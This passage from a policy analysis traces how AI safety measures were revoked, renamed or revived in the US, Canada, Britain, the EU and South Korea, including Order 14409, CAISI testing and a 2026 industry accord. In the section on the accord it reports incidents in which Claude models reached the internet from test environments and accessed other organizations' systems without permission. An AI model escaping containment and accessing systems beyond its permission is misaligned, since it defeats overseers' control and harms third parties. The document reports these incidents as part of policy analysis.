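The edit was also not straightforward to carry out. In August 2026, more than a year later, the web page for NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) still listed a revised version as in progress. Deleting the word "diversity" would be quick, but the framework treats fairness as one of seven features of trustworthy AI, alongside safety, security and reliability. NIST could read the instruction narrowly and leave that feature alone, or read it broadly and rewrite much of the document.

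The same plan also included new safety work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it called for the Commerce Department's renamed testing body to work with frontier model developers to evaluate national security risks, including new kinds of cyberattack and AI help with weapons of mass destruction. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, welcomed this section on behalf of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group.

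The plan's recommendations on incident response led to a NIST workshop in May 2026, with more than 400 participants, on how to handle cyberattacks on AI systems and harms from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST's report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), suggests further work on sharing information about incidents and on resources to help model developers prepare. Like the evaluations, all of this was voluntary for companies.

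### A partisan item from the other side

On the day the Action Plan came out, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking," requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality," bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

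The order calls diversity policy an "existential threat to reliable AI." Its examples include an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers. New contracts must include the two principles, and a vendor that breaks them and fails to fix the problem must pay for removing its model. Vendors can satisfy part of the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as the standing instructions they give a model.

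A senior official told FedScoop that diversity policy was the "main" target. At the signing, Trump urged companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology," according to NTD's *Trump Releases AI Action Plan, Signs 3 Executive Orders*. Tech Policy Press noted that the order gave little detail on how agencies would judge neutrality. It expected digital rights groups to object to the government policing speech.

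Trump's own order combines a requirement that models admit uncertainty, a technical standard that many Democrats could support, with an attack on "transgenderism" and "critical race theory." A Democratic president who revoked the order for its language would also revoke the truthfulness standard, unless someone made an effort to keep it.

The order is also evidence that the administration was willing to put some pressure on developers when it cared enough about the goal. Trump wrote in it that the government should be slow to regulate how private companies' models work, so he relied on purchasing rules. But these rules can change what companies build for everyone, because maintaining a separate model for the government is expensive.

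### Which explanation fits

Sorting the provisions by whether they were binding on companies and whether they were partisan helps separate the explanations.

| Provision | Binding on companies? | Partisan content? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on powerful models | Yes | Little in the text | Ended |
| NIST's work on testing | No | Some, by association | Continued |
| Testing of agencies' own AI | No | Little | Kept |
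| Notice and opt-out for people affected by agencies' AI | No | Little | Cut |
| Checks on agencies' AI for group disparities | No | Yes | Cut |
| Diversity references in NIST's framework | No | Yes | Marked for deletion |

Opposition to binding rules explains the end of the reporting duty better than its packaging with the civil rights section does. The Trump administration seems unlikely to have kept the duty even if Biden had put it in a separate order. Officials had several chances to bring it back without the civil rights section, and they chose voluntary cooperation each time, including in Order 14409 in 2026. The White House also opposed the Utah bill, which had no diversity provisions. Doubts about Biden's legal authority would have been another reason to end the duty. The orders and memos can't show how much of the opposition to binding rules came from lobbying.

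The voluntary safety provisions are more direct evidence that packaging has limited effects. They were in the same order as the partisan items, and Trump revoked the authority for all of them on the same day, but most of the technical work continued. Being in the package exposed that work to a review and left it without clear presidential support for about six months, until the Action Plan. This was a setback, especially for an agency trying to recruit specialists, but a much smaller one than permanent repeal would have been.

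Dislike of safety work itself probably played some part at first. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety." Five months later, the administration warned in its Action Plan that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks." It recommended tests similar to those in Biden's order, but now described them in terms of security. Officials may have learned more about the models in between, or they may have objected to the word "safety" more than to the tests. If they objected mainly to the word, the label was itself a form of packaging, and drafters could not fix that by splitting an order in two.

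The routine reversal of a predecessor's orders explains why Trump acted on his first day and why his list of revoked orders included orders of succession, but not why he left Biden's orders on data centers and cybersecurity off it. The AI order's weak legal form made it very easy to revoke. That weakness probably mattered most for the reporting duty, which had neither a finished rule nor a statute of its own.

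Packaging therefore deserves a modest share of the blame. It gave Republicans a popular reason to promise full repeal, and that promise made it awkward to save any section by name. But officials kept the voluntary parts they wanted under new titles. They dropped only one important safety provision, the only one that was mandatory for companies.

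## How pre-release testing returned in the United States in 2026

The federal government never entirely stopped testing AI models. The Commerce Department's testing body continued after Order 14110 ended and was still working with two developers in April 2026, when a new model alarmed officials across the government. Order 14409, which Trump signed that June, extended early model access to several security agencies and explicitly endorsed pre-release testing.

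### From AISI to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the AI Safety Institute (AISI) within NIST after Biden's 2023 order. NIST (2024) described AISI's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety, mainly through tests and guidelines. AISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It also formed a taskforce called TRAINS, in which experts from the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency and other agencies worked together on the national security risks of AI.

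On June 3, 2025, more than four months after Trump revoked Biden's order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science." According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), Lutnick wanted it to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also assigned it to look for foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems and to oppose "burdensome" regulation abroad, two jobs that suited the new administration.

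The center stayed within NIST and became the industry's main government contact for testing, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee. The renaming dropped the word "safety" and the broad scientific aim that went with it. Carvao (2025) saw the emphasis shift from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory, because he promised to uphold national security standards while saying they would not limit innovators. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation was more positive, and credited bipartisan support for the survival of the institute's "core mission" (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

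CAISI kept the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI but renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, MeriTalk reported. By then the TRAINS taskforce included more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

The center was small for this workload. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) put the center's budget at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. The Commerce Department hired a director for the center in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

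### Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at hacking to release widely. The company said that Mythos could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, so no fix exists. Mythos could also chain several flaws in one attack. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, under a program named Project Glasswing. OpenAI soon followed with GPT-5.5-Cyber, which had similar abilities, and also limited initial access to a small group of companies and agencies.

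Limiting access kept Mythos away from most attackers, but it also let a private company decide who could use it to fix their software first. Federal agencies and businesses around the world "scrambled" for access, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives to discuss what the model could do to banks.

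For a few weeks the administration considered much stronger measures than Biden had taken. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested licensing AI models roughly the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Officials also seemed to be considering whether to require companies to share models with the government before release. The technology industry and others in the White House objected to both ideas.

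According to the Congressional Research Service, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Its opposition to binding rules was therefore not absolute, although an order to one company is very different from a standing duty on all developers.

### The postponed order

Trump planned to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21, with the heads of leading technology companies present. The White House called the signing off hours beforehand. CSIS attributes the delay to doubts among Trump and his senior advisers and to opposition from technology executives.

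Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. Politico had published a leaked draft on May 22, and Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the two texts nearly identical. The most important difference was that the government would get up to 30 days of early access to a model instead of the draft's 90. NIST also gained a small role that it did not have in the draft, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

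The leaked draft already made access voluntary. The executives' objections in late May may therefore explain the shorter period, but they don't explain why companies have no legal duty to provide access, because the administration had already dropped that requirement. Lobbying may have contributed to that earlier decision too, since the industry had opposed mandatory sharing when officials first raised it.

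### How Order 14409 works

The text published by the White House sets up a process that begins with secret tests and ends with a limited release:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of a classified set of benchmarks for hacking ability. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model."
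2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on meets that threshold.
3. If the model does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The government must protect the developer's secrets.
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, with the aim of helping operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defenses before a wider release.

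This arrangement looks a lot like Project Glasswing, but with the government getting access first. A developer can decline at any stage, and the order explicitly states that it does not authorize a licensing requirement.

NIST, which led the technical work under Biden, now has only a consulting role, and the order doesn't name it among those the NSA director must consult about the threshold. CSIS also criticized the order for putting the Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse that coordinates the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, while the agencies with most of the government's technical expertise only advise it. The order provides no new money, and the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse in its fiscal 2027 budget.

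The Congressional Research Service said the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers refused to take part, the threshold was too narrow, or the testers needed more than 30 days. CSIS doubted that the order would change much in practice, because five of the largest developers had already agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. It expected the main effect to be extending existing tests to more agencies.

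### The framework and the September accord

The deadline for the voluntary framework was August 1. Two days later, an official confirmed that it was finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House planned to discuss the framework with companies the next day but has not published it. Trump's order called for classified benchmarks, which makes sense because publishing them would tell hackers exactly what the government tests for. But the order didn't require the framework itself to be secret, and unless it is published, the public can't tell what participating companies have agreed to.

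Trump signed two more documents on September 29. One was an order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's preferred term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The other was a voluntary accord with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) treats the two as separate, so a later president could drop the new term without withdrawing from the accord.

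In the accord, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes in detail, the companies accepted four layers of checks on frontier models:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them

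The accord covers more risks than the June order, including biological and chemical threats. It also asks companies to make sure their models don't break into computer systems in unintended ways. Anthropic had recently reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

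However, the accord leaves the checking to the companies and the auditors. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI firms should police themselves. Vice President Vance said he preferred working with the companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

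The accord's signatories did accept, however, that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. Biden had also obtained voluntary commitments from developers in 2023, a few months before he imposed the reporting duty. Nothing suggests that Trump plans a similar step, but a future Congress could cite the companies' signatures to support one.

### The dispute over independence

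CAISI soon became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with the new vocabulary. This time the name dropped "artificial intelligence" but kept "standards" and "innovation." The center's relationship with the White House also changed that autumn, which was more important than the new name.

In early October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). About a week later the news site The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to Reuters' summary of the story, *US AI testing agency officials to move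 to White House* (2026), Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the center about six months earlier. If so, the White House became involved around the time of the Mythos announcement, well before the center's second change of name.

In November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worried that the White House might alter or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists argued that the public is best served by nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. Others thought being closer to Trump could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money, which it needs.

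Both sides could be right. A center with $10 million and no permanent director has little influence of its own, and agencies are more likely to act on the center's warnings if the White House passes them on. But the center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The Associated Press compared this with car safety, where government researchers crash vehicles and share the results with the public. Unless CAISSI publishes results that outside researchers can check for signs of political pressure, it will find it hard to prove its independence, even if it is completely honest.

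The arrangement also creates a new risk that Democrats will come to see testing as part of Trump's agenda, just as some Republicans saw it as part of Biden's. This could happen if CAISSI's staff work for Trump's advisers and use his preferred name for the technology. Druckman and colleagues found that strongly partisan people judged the national response to COVID-19 much as they judged Trump. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) encourages this association by presenting Order 14409 alongside the repeal of Biden's AI policies and the order against "woke" AI. A Democratic president could end the early-access scheme by signing an order, and the testing agreements and the accord would be no harder to abandon.

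### Comparing 2023 and 2026

The Congressional Research Service does not say which tasks it found similar in the two orders, but the resemblance is clearest in cybersecurity. Both presidents wanted benchmarks for hacking ability, better use of AI to defend government systems, and more technical specialists. The orders differ much more in their schemes for frontier models.

| | Biden's order, 2023 | Trump's order, 2026 |
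|---|---|---|
| Legal force for developers | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| What the government receives | Training plans, security measures and the company's test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
| Models covered | Those above a published threshold of computing power | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability |
| Main risks | Biological weapons, hacking, influence operations, models copying themselves | Hacking |
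| Lead agency | Commerce | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the NSA setting the threshold |
| Public information | NIST guidelines published, company reports confidential | Benchmarks classified, framework unpublished |

Trump's version is stronger in some respects. The government has access to the model itself, so it can run its own tests instead of relying on the company's. The new threshold also addresses the objection that computing power is a poor guide to danger. But the government can only measure a model it has access to. If a developer never asks whether its model qualifies, the developer and the NSA may never find out.

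Neither scheme gave the public much information about individual models. Anyone could read Biden's rules and work out roughly which companies they applied to, but that isn't possible under Trump's. Trump's scheme is also a target for foreign spies, as Biden's was.

Order 14409 did not restore most of the rest of Biden's order. It has no section on civil rights, workers, consumers or privacy. It also omits several technical safety provisions with no obvious partisan content: reports on large computing clusters and on who holds a model's weights, and the lower threshold for models trained on biological data. CAISI can still test for biological and chemical risks under its agreements, but Order 14409 does not ask the other agencies to do so.

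### Why testing returned

Testing may have returned because officials had separated it from partisan items. In 2025 the Trump administration kept AISI's staff and agreements but removed the word "safety" from its name and narrowed the list of risks. The word doesn't appear in Order 14409 either, and the Congressional Research Service noted an apparent shift from safety to security. Lutnick decided to keep the institute ten months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model can't explain that decision.

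The other reading is that new dangers forced the administration to bring testing back, and how it was packaged mattered little. The timing of the June order supports this. By July 2025 the administration had renamed the institute and endorsed national security testing in its AI Action Plan. If partisan content had been the main obstacle to a presidential order on early access, Trump could have issued one that summer. He signed one more than ten months later, about two months after Mythos appeared.

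The contents of Trump's order support the same conclusion. The order covers only hacking, the ability that had just caused the alarm. Tests for biological and chemical weapons are no more partisan than tests for hacking, and CAISI's mandate already included them. An administration that had simply been waiting for a version of testing without the civil rights provisions would probably have covered all three.

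The danger doesn't explain why the new scheme is voluntary. Trump's officials considered compulsory sharing after Mythos but dropped it when companies and colleagues objected. CSIS concluded from the postponement and softer final text that technology executives had "astonishing sway" over the administration. Lobbying and opposition to regulation therefore explain the order's form better than its lack of connection to diversity policy does.

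The second reading is more convincing for the order itself, but the first helps explain why the government could respond so quickly. In April 2026 it already had a testing center, a taskforce across several agencies and working relationships with two leading developers. Some of that might have disappeared in 2025 if officials had regarded the institute as a diversity program. But the institute's voluntary nature may have protected it just as much. Companies seldom seek more resources for an agency that can punish them, and OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

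### What the government lost in the gap

A little more than 16 months passed between the revocation of Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and the signing of Order 14409. The government's largest loss in that time was the information companies had been required to give it. Until May 2026, CAISI had agreements only with Anthropic and OpenAI, so for most of that time no federal AI order or public agreement committed Google, Microsoft or xAI to tell it about dangerous abilities before releasing a model. Biden's reporting requirement would have applied to any of them that trained a large enough model.

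Without regular reports from every leading developer, the government also lost the chance to build a record of how quickly hacking ability was improving and how well companies protected their models from theft. With that record, officials might have been less surprised by Mythos. This is uncertain, because CAISI's agreement with Anthropic provided for access to major new models before release. CAISI may have known about Mythos early while other agencies did not, in which case the failure was partly a failure to share information within the government.

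The reporting duty might have lapsed partway through the 16 months even without a change of president, because its rule was unfinished and the law behind it was close to expiring. The whole period therefore shouldn't be counted as a loss caused by the revocation.

During the gap, TRAINS grew, NIST kept writing guidance, and the center published reports on how safely certain AI systems performed. The center had stopped publishing these reports by August 2026, when Congress asked about the missing ones. The public may have learned more from federal testing during the gap than it has since Trump's order.

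## AI policy reversals in Canada, Britain, the European Union and South Korea

Since the start of 2025, Canada, Britain, the European Union and South Korea have each dropped, renamed, delayed or softened an AI measure. None had the American combination of a binding safety duty, a civil rights agenda and a new president hostile to both. If safety measures suffered setbacks there too, partisan packaging can't be the only cause.

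### Canada's Bill C-27

In June 2022 Justin Trudeau's Liberal government introduced Bill C-27, which the law firm Gowling WLG describes as a bundle of three initiatives. One would have replaced Canada's main privacy law for businesses, and another would have created a tribunal for privacy cases. The third was the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems. AIDA left the government to define "high-impact" later.

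AIDA's place in a privacy bill surprised many people, according to another law firm, McInnes Cooper (2025), and many critics objected that the government had not seriously consulted industry or civil society first. AIDA did cover biased results, but it borrowed its definition of bias from existing human rights law, and critics on all sides complained more about the vague definitions and the lack of consultation.

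Members of Parliament had some opportunity to separate the bill's parts. At second reading, the Speaker of the House of Commons allowed one vote on the two privacy parts and another on AIDA. Both passed, so the whole bill went to the industry committee.

A timeline on the legal publishing site Mondaq covers 31 committee meetings and 69 witnesses on Canada's privacy and AI bill. Harms from AI came up in 65 percent of meetings and the privacy tribunal in 60 percent. While the committee was still hearing witnesses, the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed amendments to both parts of the bill. The committee then began reviewing the bill clause by clause but never finished.

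On January 6, 2025, Trudeau announced that he would resign, and the governor general granted his request to prorogue Parliament. The law firm Blakes (2025) explains that prorogation ends the session and all pending bills, so C-27 died without ever losing a vote. Privacy lawyer Constantine Karbaliotis told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that all the parties shared responsibility because they had all promised in the last election to update the privacy laws.

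Packaging can also do damage through delay, because the slowest part of a bill can hold up the rest even if nobody dislikes any of it. Suppose the privacy parts had a 70 percent chance of getting through committee in time and AIDA had a 50 percent chance. The whole bill's chance would be at most 50 percent, and only 35 percent if the causes of delay were unrelated.

An earlier privacy bill, C-11, also died, though it had no AI act attached. The government introduced it in November 2020, and it lapsed when Parliament dissolved for an election the following August. C-27 had more than three times as long and still didn't pass, which suggests that AIDA may have slowed it down. But the committee gave the tribunal nearly as much attention, and privacy reform could easily have failed again without AIDA.

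Mark Carney's Liberals won Canada's April 2025 election, and the new AI minister, Evan Solomon, soon said he wanted less emphasis on warnings and regulation. In June 2026 the government separately released an AI strategy, a bill to keep children under 16 off social media and a privacy bill, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies*. The privacy bill was the Liberals' third attempt since 2020.

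That bill, C-36, would allow fines of up to C$25 million or 5 percent of global revenue and give people rights regarding automated decisions, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026). The law professor Michael Geist estimated that it would not take effect until about 2030. The bill revives the privacy reform but not AIDA's general duties for high-impact systems.

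The same party could therefore have brought back both halves of its package, but it brought back only one. If packaging had been AIDA's only problem, Solomon could have introduced it as a separate bill. He seems to have objected to broad AI regulation itself, or at least to have thought it less urgent than growth. Canada's AI safety institute, which Trudeau's government had set up in November 2024, did not depend on C-27 and outlived it.

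The new privacy bill may also have a packaging problem. The government plans one powerful regulator for both privacy and online safety, according to Global News' *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work*. A later government that objected to the regulator's decisions about social media might weaken it, weakening privacy enforcement as well, even though separate laws would cover the two subjects.

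### Britain's AI Security Institute

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government launched the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, alongside an international summit on AI safety. The institute researches the risks of advanced models and tests them, relying on developers to give it access voluntarily. It has no statute of its own, so Labour could have closed it without asking Parliament after winning the July 2024 election.

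Labour kept the institute. Peter Kyle, who became technology secretary, had said in opposition that a Labour government would legally require companies to share their test results. The party's manifesto also promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. When Kyle renamed the institute seven months after the election, the government still had not introduced a bill to do either.

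Kyle announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, on February 14, 2025, at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025).

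Officials disagreed with outside observers about how much had changed. Kyle told the UK Parliament in a written statement that the new name better described the priorities the institute had always had, and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But in 2023 the government had described a remit that ran from bias and misinformation to humans losing control of AI. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the new focus a significant departure. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, told The Independent that he was "deeply concerned."

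The government made an administrative change that separated work on bias, a potentially partisan subject, from model testing, but it kept both. Kyle's statement, as recorded by Parallel Parliament (2025), assigned bias to other parts of the department and mentioned the Fairness Innovation Challenge, a program that funds ways to reduce bias in AI. The public may still have less reason to expect independent tests of bias in the most capable models, because the institute with access to those models no longer covers bias.

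The institute continued its main technical work, testing models for their ability to help with cyberattacks and weapons. It also added a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. In July 2025 it started the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £15 million for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. This research is AI safety in the old sense, whatever the institute is called. In 2026 the institute was still much better funded than its American counterpart.

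The institute's work on bias can't have seriously threatened its survival in the election, because bias was still part of the remit when Labour decided to keep the institute. Domestic partisanship also doesn't explain well why a center-left government would drop it. Three days before Kyle's announcement, Vance had attacked excessive concern about safety at the Paris summit, where Britain joined the United States in declining to sign the final declaration. The government may instead have wanted to keep Washington's cooperation, since a security body that stays out of arguments about speech is easier for American officials to work with. It may also have wanted a small institute to do fewer things. The official documents support the second reason but would be unlikely to mention the first.

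### The EU's withdrawn liability proposal

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two EU laws on compensation for harm. One updated the rules on defective products to cover software, including AI. The other, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue over harm from an AI system. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output.

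The EU adopted the product liability rules in 2024, and they apply to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. The AI Liability Directive stalled, and in February 2025 the Commission said it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. It formally did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German conservative handling the proposal in the European Parliament, had wanted to keep it.

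The directive was legally separate from the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, and contained nothing resembling a diversity program. This separation may even have made it easier to drop, because nobody had to reopen a larger agreement. Business opposition and doubts about whether it was still needed after the product rules explain its failure more plausibly than packaging does.

### The Digital Omnibus

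The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is a large package. It bans some uses of AI, regulates "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, education and medical devices, requires labels on AI-generated content, and puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. The high-risk rules combine checks for bias with requirements on accuracy, cybersecurity and human oversight.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of its Digital Omnibus package, with the AI amendments in a separate proposal from the changes to privacy, data and other digital laws. The AI proposal became law in July 2026, while the rest was still going through the legislative process that month, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026). The separation mattered because the Act's main high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, and a dispute over privacy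 could have prevented lawmakers from postponing them in time.

The final terms appear in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Part of the AI Act | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | Rules apply from August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Rules apply from August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
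| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Required from August 2, 2026 | Systems already on the market have until December 2, 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must support it, but need not guarantee any level |
| AI in machinery | Mostly under the AI Act | Mostly under machinery law, with matching requirements to follow |
| AI that makes fake sexual images of real people or child abuse material | No specific ban | Banned from December 2, 2026, with exceptions for systems that have adequate safeguards |
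| General-purpose models | Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 | Same date |

The Commission said the delay was needed because technical standards and national enforcement bodies weren't ready. This was a real problem, since companies would have had to comply before the standards were finished. But the omnibus also included changes unrelated to the late standards, such as lighter paperwork and lower maximum fines for medium-sized companies. The Commission presented these as ways to reduce burdens and help European firms compete.

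Legislators edited the package item by item, as the law firm Cuatrecasas traces in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start only after it confirmed that standards were available, subject to a final deadline, but Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on fixed dates. Parliament also rejected a proposal to eliminate companies' AI literacy duty. Parliament and the Council each added a version of the ban on sexual deepfakes, which was not in the Commission's proposal.

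The European Parliament approved the final text on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to HowTheyVote.eu, a site that compiles the Parliament's voting records, support came mainly from the center-right European People's Party (167 of the 168 members who voted), the Socialists and Democrats (114 of 129), the liberal Renew group (57 of 68) and the Greens (35 of 46). The Left mostly voted against. The conservative and nationalist groups mostly abstained, including 62 of 75 European Conservatives and Reformists and 51 of 77 Patriots for Europe.

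Three months earlier, Parliament had adopted its negotiating position by a much wider margin, 569 to 45 with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). That version would have moved all the listed product laws, not just the one on machinery, to the lighter arrangement. Groups on the right may have abstained in June because the compromise removed less regulation than they had wanted. National politics mattered too. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that most French members abstained, including many from Renew and the Socialists.

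The deepfake ban probably made the package easier for the center-left and the Greens to support, because they could vote for a new protection while accepting the delays. A package can therefore help weaken safety rules as well as pass them. The voting records can't show how many members would have accepted the delays alone.

The omnibus left the rules for general-purpose models almost unchanged. It amended one article in that chapter, which covers codes of practice, the voluntary guides to complying with the rules. The Commission can no longer give a code general legal validity through a separate act, but it must still assess whether the code is adequate and publish the result. The law firm Steptoe confirms that the omnibus did not suspend or defer model developers' existing duties.

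The Commission began enforcing those duties on schedule, according to *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office more power over applications that developers build on their own models, including the authority to inspect premises and impose fines.

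These outcomes don't follow party lines. The delay covers requirements on cybersecurity and accuracy as well as bias, because all of them apply to high-risk systems. Legislators even extended companies' permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias, though they didn't require anyone to look for it. By contrast, Trump's officials had removed checks for group disparities from federal AI policy a year earlier.

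The difference in burden is a more plausible explanation. The postponed rules affect many employers, schools and manufacturers, while the rules for the most capable models affect a few large developers, a contrast similar to the one between Colorado and California. But the model rules were also further along. They had applied since August 2025, with enforcement to follow a year later, and many developers had already signed a code of practice. Legislators may have left the model rules alone because they were ready, covered urgent risks, or drew complaints from fewer companies.

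### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea passed its AI law during a political crisis that could have put the law at risk. The National Assembly merged 19 AI bills into one and passed it on December 26, 2024, with almost no votes against. Less than two weeks earlier, the Assembly had impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol for declaring martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and Lee Jae-myung of the rival Democratic Party won the presidency in June.

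South Korea's AI law still took effect on schedule on January 22, 2026. MLex's *South Korea's landmark AI law to go into full force as planned* (2026) summarizes an official statement that attributes the law's passage to an agreement between the ruling and opposition parties.

The AI Basic Act combines support for the AI industry with regulation. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes three sets of rules: transparency requirements for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact AI. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, which is trivial for a large developer.

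Lee's government softened the law without repealing any of its safety requirements. It will wait at least a year before starting fact-finding investigations or imposing fines, as Yoo (2026) reported in *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*. An analysis published by the IAPP before the law took effect quotes official documents that describe the intended effect as "identical to a regulatory moratorium." It also argues that officials narrowed the law's reach through the enforcement decree, the detailed regulations that put the law into practice.

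The government also renamed the National AI Committee the National AI Strategy Committee, which the same analysis interprets as a move from oversight toward economic growth. The Assembly wrote the committee's new role into law on December 30, 2025, according to BABL AI's *South Korea's Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*, which translates the committee's name as the Presidential Council on National Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The statute had support from both parties and kept its text and starting date, but the executive could still delay enforcing it.

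The party that won the presidency already had a majority in the Assembly in 2024 and had voted for the law, so Lee did not have to decide whether to keep an opponent's program. The cross-party vote therefore may not explain why the law survived. The law also gave companies subsidies and other support in exchange for light duties, so the industry had less reason to demand repeal than it would have had under heavy penalties.

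### Comparing the cases

| Measure | Legal form | Cross-party support | Partisan content | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's Bill C-27 | Bill that never passed | Passed second reading, no final vote | Little | Died, and only the privacy reform returned |
| UK institute | Government body without its own statute | Both main parties kept it | Some, on bias and misinformation | Kept, with a new name and narrower remit |
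| EU AI Liability Directive | Proposal that never passed | No final vote | Little | Withdrawn |
| EU AI Act | Statute | The main centrist groups and most Greens backed the changes | Some, on bias | Partly delayed, with model rules spared |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Statute | Almost unanimous | Little | In force, with fines postponed |

Partisan content does not predict these outcomes well. The two measures that failed had little of it, and the British institute survived an election even though its remit included some. Legal form is a better predictor, because both statutes survived and both unfinished proposals failed. However, Britain's institute also lasted, although it had the weakest legal form of any measure that took effect. A program that costs companies little may not need much legal protection.

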